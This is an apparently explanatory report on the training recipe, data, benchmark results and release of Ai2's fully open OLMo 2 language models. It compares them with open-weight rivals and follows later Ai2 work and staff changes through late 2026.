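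**Weight decay on embeddings.** Weight decay multiplies each parameter by slightly less than 1 at every training step to keep it from growing too large. It made the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model, very short. Normalisation magnifies small changes in a short vector, which leads to large gradients in the early layers. Exempting the embeddings from weight decay reduced the spike score from 0.16 to 0.092. For OLMoE, Muennighoff and colleagues found that decaying the embeddings made little difference to performance, if anything a slight improvement, and they kept the decay for simplicity. OLMoE still trained on 5 trillion tokens without major loss spikes, so the exemption is evidently not essential for a model of its size.

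### What short experiments miss

Some of these disagreements may come from the length of the tests. In the OLMoE test that needed about 450 billion tokens to give a clear result, Muennighoff and colleagues compared initial weights drawn from a normal distribution with weights drawn from a truncated one, which excludes values beyond three standard deviations. The model with the untruncated distribution eventually began to diverge. OLMo 2's training recipe also uses a truncated distribution.

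A short run can expose a harmful setting, but a setting that causes no problems in a short run may still be unsafe over trillions of tokens. Walsh and colleagues tested initialisation with deliberately unstable runs, which reveal some problems sooner but may miss those that build up slowly.

The 32B model completed its pretraining on 6.06 trillion tokens. This is strong evidence for the combined recipe, although the 32B model is less than half the size of the failed 70B model.

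### The learning rate matters less than it seems

The team next tested how high to set the peak learning rate. They trained 7B models with peak rates of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 30 × 10⁻⁴. The highest rate caused loss spikes during warm-up, and the team soon abandoned it. Among the others, higher rates gave a lower loss at first, but lower rates did better later. The loss at 3 × 10⁻⁴ fell below the loss at 6 × 10⁻⁴ only well after 200 billion tokens, so a shorter experiment would have made the higher rate look better.

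Even that lead mostly disappeared when the team took each model after 300 billion tokens and lowered its learning rate to zero over another 50 billion. All four ended with nearly the same loss, and their average scores on nine multiple-choice tests ranged only from 62.5 to 64.1. The models with higher learning rates had done worse before this reduction, but they gained about that much more from it.

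The result held for longer training. After 2 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of selected text, the models with peak learning rates of 3 and 6 × 10⁻⁴ scored 73.8 and 73.9. The model with the higher rate scored 2.8 points better on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, but Walsh and colleagues do not consider that difference dependable without more study. They lacked the resources to test how far the range of equally good rates extends.

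### Choosing data for the second stage

OLMo-0424 had already shown the value of finishing on selected data. For OLMo 2, the team tried to separate the effect of the data from that of the falling learning rate. They took a 7B model after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and trained copies of it on different mixes for 50 billion tokens each, lowering the learning rate to zero every time:

| Data in the second stage | Multiple-choice tests | Tests with written answers | MMLU | 200 maths questions |
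|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second stage | 69.6 | 63.2 | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Same mix as pretraining | 74.0 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
| Better web pages, code and reference texts | 75.2 | 63.8 | 63.1 | 28.5 |
| Better web pages, reference texts, maths and instructions | 75.7 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

Lowering the learning rate on the old data produced 4.4 of the 6.1 points gained on multiple-choice tests, but only 1.3 of the 7 points gained on tests with written answers. It did not help with mathematics, so the improvement there came from the new data.

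The final collection is called Dolmino Mix 1124. In the 50-billion-token version for the 7B model, 47% of the text came from web pages that had passed two quality filters, 21% was mathematics and 17% was Flan. The rest came from Wikipedia, Wikibooks, academic papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

### Microanneals and the TinyGSM example

To save compute, the team tested sources of mathematical text with what they call microanneals instead of a 50-billion-token run for each source. In each microanneal, they mixed a small maths source with a similar amount of general web text, trained a pretrained 7B model on the mixture while lowering the learning rate to zero, and tested the resulting model. They ran 19 microanneals on 130 billion tokens in total, fewer than three 50-billion-token runs would have used.

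The most striking result involved TinyGSM, a set of 11 million synthetic word problems whose solutions are short Python programs. In an invented example, a baker sells 12 loaves at $3 each and pays $10 for flour. To find the baker's earnings, the program would assign 12 * 3 to one variable and that value minus 10 to another. The team kept solutions that ran correctly and consisted only of such assignments, and noted the value each line produced, here 36 and 26. They then used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to rewrite the annotated solutions as prose.

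| Training data, mixed with web text | Score on 200 maths questions |
|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 28.5 |
| TinyGSM solutions as annotated code | 25.0 |
| TinyGSM solutions rewritten as prose | 65.5 |
| The same prose, repeated twice | 70.0 |

The same mathematics helped the model when written as prose but not when written as code. The pretraining mix contained only 2% code, and the test requires the model to work through a problem in words. The prose run was about twice as long, at 6.4 billion tokens against 3.2 billion, but that is unlikely to explain the result, because training on the code version made the model slightly worse.

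The team used only these 200 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions to make decisions, so each question is worth half a point. The difference between code and prose is 81 questions, too large to be chance. Other conclusions are less secure. For example, using about 200 million tokens of other maths text twice instead of once raised the score from 63.5 to 66.0, a difference of only five questions.

### Averaging the final checkpoints

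The team ran mid-training several times from the same pretrained checkpoint, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the resulting weights. The 7B model is the average of three runs on 50 billion tokens each. The 13B and 32B models each combine three runs on 100 billion tokens and one on 300 billion.

In tests on six data mixes, the average of three checkpoints matched or beat the best single checkpoint on MMLU and two broader sets of tests, with gains of up to 2 points. Walsh and colleagues report that this was always the case, but their results show that averaging lowered one mix's score on the 200 maths questions from 60.5 to 43.0. Teams that average checkpoints therefore still need to test the result.

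### How much mid-training added

The table shows scores before and after mid-training, including for a 1B model the team used for experiments. DROP tests reading comprehension, often with questions that require counting or arithmetic.

| Model | Average of ten tests | MMLU | DROP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 31.9 → 43.7 | 26.9 → 44.3 | 25.1 → 34.0 | 3.3 → 43.8 |
| 7B | 53.0 → 62.9 | 59.8 → 63.7 | 40.7 → 60.8 | 24.1 → 67.5 |
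| 13B | 58.9 → 68.3 | 63.4 → 67.5 | 49.6 → 70.7 | 37.3 → 75.1 |
| 32B | 66.3 → 73.3 | 72.9 → 74.9 | 57.2 → 74.3 | 56.2 → 78.8 |

After mid-training, the 7B model scored higher than the 13B model had before mid-training. But much of the improvement came from two tests, DROP and GSM8K. Without them, the average gain falls from 9.9 points to 4.5 for the 7B model and from 9.4 to 4.3 for the 13B model.

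The GSM8K gain reflects deliberate training, since Dolmino includes that benchmark's training questions, copies of them with different numbers, and millions of similar problems. The DROP gain is harder to interpret. The team had removed Flan documents that overlapped with test questions, but in *Olmo 3*, the report on the next generation, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a new search tool that found benchmark questions in the same Flan subset, including some from DROP. When they removed all the benchmark material they found, their model's DROP score fell noticeably. OLMo 2's DROP score may therefore be inflated, although the material they removed also included over 60,000 DROP training examples, which a model can legitimately learn from.

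### Post-training

OLMo 2's post-training follows the Tülu 3 recipe, which Ai2 also used for the January 2025 version of OLMoE. Supervised finetuning of the 7B and 13B models used example answers to about 939,000 prompts. Preference tuning used ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4o to determine which answers counted as better. The final stage, reinforcement learning, used maths problems and instructions with checkable constraints. The 13B model's average over ten tests was 56.6 after supervised finetuning, 62.0 after preference tuning and 63.4 after reinforcement learning. About half of the gain from preference tuning came from AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat answers. The safety score fell from 94.3 to 89.7 over the last two stages. Reinforcement learning took three rounds because, after the first round, the model was worse at maths than an earlier development version. Soon after the November release,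 the team found that the instruct models' tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, had lost some of the base models' rules for splitting text. The team retrained the instruct models and relabelled the originals as previews.

### What Olmo 3 kept

Olmo 3 kept most of this recipe. Ettinger and colleagues describe its 7B and 32B models as having largely the same hyperparameters as OLMo 2. The models also use OLMo 2's tokenizer and the same peak learning rates, 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the 7B and 6 × 10⁻⁴ for the 32B. The main change to the architecture helps with longer texts by limiting attention to the most recent 4,096 tokens in three of every four layers. The pretraining data changed much more, with a newly filtered web collection and a large set of academic PDFs.

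Ettinger and colleagues kept mid-training and microanneals, but made an important correction to the microanneals. The OLMo 2 team had compared each microanneal with the model before it, so the measured gains included the effect of lowering the learning rate. For most of their tests, Ettinger and colleagues added a second run of the same length on web text alone, which isolates the contribution of the new data. They reused Dolmino's 10.7 billion tokens of maths, except for passages that matched benchmark questions, and added new sources for code, general knowledge and step-by-step reasoning.

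They also averaged two mid-training runs for the 32B model, which raised its average maths score 2.9 points above one run's and 1.6 above the other's. Post-training kept the same three methods but extended reinforcement learning to code and general chat.

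## How competitive the fully open models were, what was released, and what followed to December 2026

Walsh and colleagues place OLMo 2's base models on the Pareto frontier of performance and training computation, meaning that no model in their comparison scored higher on average with the same number of FLOPs or fewer. They say the base models often match or beat the open-weight families Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Google's Gemma 2 with less computation. They call the instruct models "competitive with open-weight only models of comparable size" and with some closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. Interconnects had introduced the 7B and 13B models more modestly, as competitive with Llama 3.1 8B.

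### Testing the claim for the base models

The team used six of its ten benchmarks to guide development. It held out the other four (AGIEval, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA) and did not run OLMo 2 on them before release. The last two columns show each group's average, calculated from the published scores.

| Base model | FLOPs (×10²³) | Ten tests | Six development tests | Four held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
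| **OLMo 2 7B** | 1.8 | 62.9 | 67.1 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 | 61.8 | 65.8 | 55.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.2 | 67.4 | 68.9 | 65.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4 | 67.8 | 71.2 | 62.8 |
| **OLMo 2 13B** | 4.6 | 68.3 | 72.7 | 61.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 16 | 72.3 | 72.7 | 71.6 |
| **OLMo 2 32B** | 13 | 73.3 | 77.1 | 67.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 35 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 71.6 |

For OLMo 2 32B, the usual formula gives 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (6.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, or 13 in the table's units. For Qwen 2.5 32B it gives about 35, assuming the maximum of 18 trillion tokens that Alibaba reported. Walsh and colleagues list 35 in their table of instruct models but 16 in their table of base models. The 16 is probably a copying error, since it is also their figure for Qwen 2.5 14B, and it makes OLMo 2 look less efficient than it was.

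The frontier claim holds for all the models whose computation the team could estimate. The team could not estimate it for Mistral's models or for Qwen 3, a newer family whose 14B model averaged 73.6, slightly above OLMo 2 32B. Gemma 2 9B is an exception to the "fewer FLOPs" claim, since it took slightly less computation than OLMo 2 13B and its average was only half a point lower.

OLMo 2 7B beat Llama 3.1 8B by an average of 1.1 points with a quarter of the computation. That lead depends on GSM8K, where OLMo 2 scored 67.5 and Llama 56.5. Without GSM8K, both models average 62.4, so it is fairer to say that OLMo 2 matched Llama, which is still a good result given how much less computation it used.

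OLMo 2 compares less well with Qwen 2.5. At all three sizes, it comes within two points of Qwen or beats it on the development tests, but falls 7 to 10 points behind on the held-out ones. One possible reason is that the OLMo team fitted its recipe to the development tests. But Qwen is particularly strong at exams and mathematics, which make up most of the held-out group, and its developers may have used some of those tests themselves. Walsh and colleagues say they cannot know which tests other developers monitored, and ask all developers to declare them.

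This comparison also depends on DROP, a development test of reading whose questions were later found in OLMo 2's training data. OLMo 2 32B leads Qwen 2.5 32B on DROP by 21 points. Excluding it raises Qwen's average lead from 1.6 points across all ten tests to about 4 across the other nine.

GSM8K was only partly held out. The final scores exclude the 200 test questions that had guided the choice of mid-training data and cover the other 1,119. The model had not seen these questions, but Dolmino's maths data had trained it on others of the same type. The score therefore shows that the model learned to solve this kind of problem, but is weak evidence of how it would do on unfamiliar mathematics. Llama 3.1 8B is slightly ahead of OLMo 2 7B on the other three held-out tests. OLMo 2 7B improved on OLMo-0424 in all four, by between 6 and 40 points, which supports the team's view that its gains carried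 over to tests it had not tracked during development.

### Testing the claim for the instruct models

On ten tests of instruct models, OLMo 2 32B averaged 68.8, ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo at 60.5, GPT-4o mini at 65.7 and Qwen 2.5 32B at 68.1. The order again depends on DROP, where GPT-4o mini scored only 36.3, about half the score of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. DROP awards points for overlap with the expected words, so a chat model can lose points by giving a correct answer in a full sentence. That may explain why GPT-4o mini's score was so low compared with its other results.

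| Instruct model | Ten tests | Without DROP | MATH | MMLU | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OLMo 2 32B** | 68.8 | 67.8 | 49.7 | 77.3 | 85.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.7 | 69.0 | 67.9 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68.1 | 70.3 | 77.9 | 84.7 | 82.4 |

Both rivals overtake OLMo 2 when DROP is left out of the average. OLMo 2 can still fairly be called competitive on average, but not on MATH, a set of competition problems on which Qwen leads by 28 points.

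The 7B instruct model did worse than its base model's scores would suggest. It averaged 56.5, behind Llama 3.1 8B at 59.1 and Qwen 2.5 7B at 61.6. Tülu 3 8B, which Ai2 made by applying nearly the same post-training recipe to Meta's Llama 3.1 base model, averaged 60.7. OLMo 2 was far ahead of it on safety (93.3 against 75.4), but trailed by almost 7 points on average without the safety tests, and by nearly 18 on BigBenchHard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Llama 3.1 8B thus seems to have been a better starting point for an assistant than the tie between the base models implied.

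### Objections to the comparison

All these benchmarks are in English, and most resemble school or university exams. Walsh and colleagues limit their claim for the base models to "English academic benchmarks", a qualification missing from the abstract. They also dropped the code category, one of six in the Tülu 3 evaluation, because programming was not a target for OLMo 2. That is reasonable for a research model, but an average over the remaining categories cannot show whether OLMo 2 could replace Qwen or Llama for general use.

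The 1B OLMo 2 instruct model averaged 42.7, above Qwen 2.5 1.5B at 41.7 and Llama 3.2 1B at 39.3. But Qwen scored almost 20 points higher on both MMLU and MATH, and OLMo 2 no longer leads if the safety tests are excluded.

A more serious objection is that some of OLMo 2's ability came from competing companies' models, which helped to make its training data. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated about 6.5 billion of the 10.7 billion maths tokens in Dolmino. GPT-4o generated another 230 million, judged the answers for preference tuning, and labelled the examples used to train a filter for mathematical text. A classifier trained on 400,000 pages graded by Llama 3 70B also helped select the web pages for mid-training.

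Ai2 published the resulting text, so anyone can read it, remove it or train on it. Repeating the process is harder. Qwen's weights are public, but regenerating the GPT-4o material would require OpenAI to keep offering the same version.

The FLOPs estimate leaves out the computation used to produce this data, but this hardly matters for the Qwen portion. Generating text takes about 2 × parameters × tokens operations, a third of what training on it takes, so generating 6.5 billion tokens with a 7B model took roughly 10²⁰ FLOPs. Reading the prompts might double that, to about a thousandth of OLMo 2 7B's training computation. The estimate also leaves out the larger amount of computation used to train Qwen and GPT-4o.

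The estimate also excludes experiments and failed runs. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) puts exploratory work at 82% of the total effort in some cases. Other developers' estimates also omit this work, so the omission does not obviously favour either side. However, a newcomer who budgeted only for the final run would not have enough money.

Energy use gives a partial check on the formula. Walsh and colleagues report that the chips used 131 megawatt-hours to pretrain OLMo 2 7B, compared with 1,022 for Llama 3.1 8B. This nearly eightfold difference is larger than the fourfold difference in FLOPs, but the Llama figure comes from Meta, which may have counted differently.

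### What Ai2 released

| | OLMoE-1B-7B | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Base and instruct models, in two versions | Base and instruct models at 7B, 13B and 32B |
| Pretraining data | The full mix | The same mix, as OLMo 2 Mix 1124 |
| Second-stage data | The selected mix used for the January 2025 version | Dolmino Mix 1124, drawn from 843 billion tokens of source text |
| Post-training data | Example answers and preference pairs; checkable tasks for the 2025 version | Example answers, preference pairs and checkable tasks |
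| Code | Training and evaluation | Data preparation, pretraining, post-training and evaluation |
| Training logs | Yes | Yes, for each size |
| Checkpoints | One every 5,000 steps | Thousands in total |
| Licences | Apache 2.0 for weights and code; ODC-By, which requires credit, for the data mix | Apache 2.0 where possible, otherwise the most permissive licence available |

An outsider can use these files to continue training from a checkpoint or change the data for the second stage, but training a model from the beginning takes far more computation. Ai2 used two clusters for OLMo 2, one in Texas with 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips and one in Iowa with 1,280. If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of its rated peak, the 32B run would take around 37 days on the Texas cluster. It would take about 13 years on a single server with eight such chips, and the 7B run would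 take 21 months.

Walsh and colleagues also published some of their practical knowledge about large training runs. The training code is in Python, which pauses from time to time to clear unused memory. When thousands of processes work in step, a pause in one delays all the others, so the OLMo 2 software makes them pause together. Ai2's scheduling system also tests each machine before giving it a job by having it multiply two arrays, and takes the machine out of service if it fails the test.

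### Research that needed the files

The training data matters most to researchers who want to explain what a model knows. Yuan He, then at Oxford, was first author of *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, which links a model's uneven treatment of equivalent statements to how often the people or things in those statements appear in the pretraining data. Outsiders cannot count those appearances for Llama or Qwen. Yuan He told Ai2 that Olmo had "uniquely enabled" the work.

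Other studies depend on checkpoints. Walsh and colleagues cite work that used the checkpoints of earlier fully open models to study how models pick up concepts during training. In November 2026 Ai2 listed more recent outside work that used its open releases, including studies that found unintended behaviours, gaps in medical knowledge and reuse of human-written text. These uses require a model good enough to show the behaviour being studied, but not necessarily the best of its size. The first OLMo did not meet that requirement on exam questions.

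### Olmo 3 and later mixture-of-experts models

Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, after Tafjord had moved to Google DeepMind. Ettinger and colleagues describe the Olmo 3 base models as the strongest fully open ones in their tests, ahead of Stanford's Marin and the Swiss AI initiative's Apertus, and as competitive with Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. This claim is broader than the one for OLMo 2 because the evaluation now included programming.

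By then, however, the strongest open-weight models were reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Ettinger and colleagues compared their reasoning model, Olmo 3-Think 32B, with Qwen 3 32B and claimed only that it narrowed the gap, having been trained on about a sixth as many tokens. Nathan Lambert, a leader of the post-training work, later wrote in *Farewell Ai2*, published in Interconnects, that the team had been too slow to react to reasoning models, even though Tülu 3 had already used similar methods.

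Part of the remaining gap was due to the length of the reinforcement learning run. After the release, the team continued the 32B model's run for another 21 days on 224 chips and published the result in December as Olmo 3.1 Think. Its score rose by more than 5 points on AIME, a mathematics competition, and by more than 20 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions.

Ai2 also returned to mixture-of-experts models. FlexOlmo, which appears in Ai2's *Newsletter archive* for August 2025, lets organisations train experts on their own private data and combine them without sharing that data. In EMO, from May 2026, groups of experts form around kinds of content during pretraining. According to Ai2, a user can keep only the group needed for a task with little loss of performance. That would ease OLMoE's main practical drawback, the need to hold every expert in memory. In October 2026 Ai2 released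 Olmo-core 3, software for training much larger mixture-of-experts models.

### Ai2 loses much of the OLMo team

Ali Farhadi, Ai2's chief executive and a senior author of the OLMo 2 paper, resigned in March 2026. Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that Farhadi wanted to work on AI at the largest scale and that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Peter Clark, who had created the ARC benchmark with Tafjord, became interim chief executive. Hilf said that work on OLMo would continue.

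Later that month Microsoft hired Farhadi and Hannaneh Hajishirzi, who co-led OLMo, for its Superintelligence team. Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers, bolstering its Superintelligence team* that at least ten people had moved from Ai2 to Microsoft by May, including the core of the OLMo team. Lambert left Ai2 separately.

Money was part of the reason. People familiar with the matter told GeekWire that Ai2's main funder, a foundation created under Paul Allen's instructions, was replacing general annual support with grants for specific proposals, and would probably favour applications over open foundation models. The foundation replied that Ai2's mission was unchanged and that its own plans were still being developed. A later grant fits the expected shift towards applications. Bishop (2026) reports in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* that Google is paying Ai2 about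 $5 million to adapt a weather model for climate projections, and that Ai2 will release the training code.

But Ai2 has not given up pretraining. It has $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia for open models for science, and in May 2026 it began using a new cluster that the project paid for. Iz Beltagy, an author of the first OLMo paper, returned as research lead of the Olmo team. In *Open by design* Beltagy lists "scaled pretraining" among the team's plans, along with new architectures and models that handle images as well as text.

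### Small models, and the distance to the frontier

Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on 30 November 2026, describes the first language models in the institute's end-of-year series of releases, five fully open base models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. They come with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, and all five follow one recipe, so researchers can study the effect of size separately from other differences. Four fifths of their layers are recurrent. These layers carry a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token, which saves memory on long inputs.

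Olmicro 2.7B averaged 56.5 on Ai2's current benchmark suite, about the same as Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B at 56.7, though it was trained on less than half as many tokens. A trend line through the four smaller models predicted its score to within 0.3 points, a good result for the kind of forecasting Tafjord and his colleagues had worked on with their model ladders. The smallest model takes about a day to pretrain on one server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, and the largest takes about a week on 16 such servers. A university group could therefore repeat the smallest run in full, which was never realistic for OLMo 2. On 1 December Ai2 released *DR Tulu 2*, a fully open research agent with 4 billion parameters that learned to search in simulated environments.

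Fully open models remain well behind the best closed and open-weight models. When Lambert left Ai2 in 2026, he wrote in *Farewell Ai2* that Olmo's performance was "far from the frontier", even among models of similar size. He thought the gap was widening most in post-training, where other laboratories were improving quickly with new methods and training on multi-step tasks. The 2025 comparisons support a less harsh verdict on OLMo 2 at its release, when a fully open 7B base model could match Llama 3.1 8B on an average of English tests.
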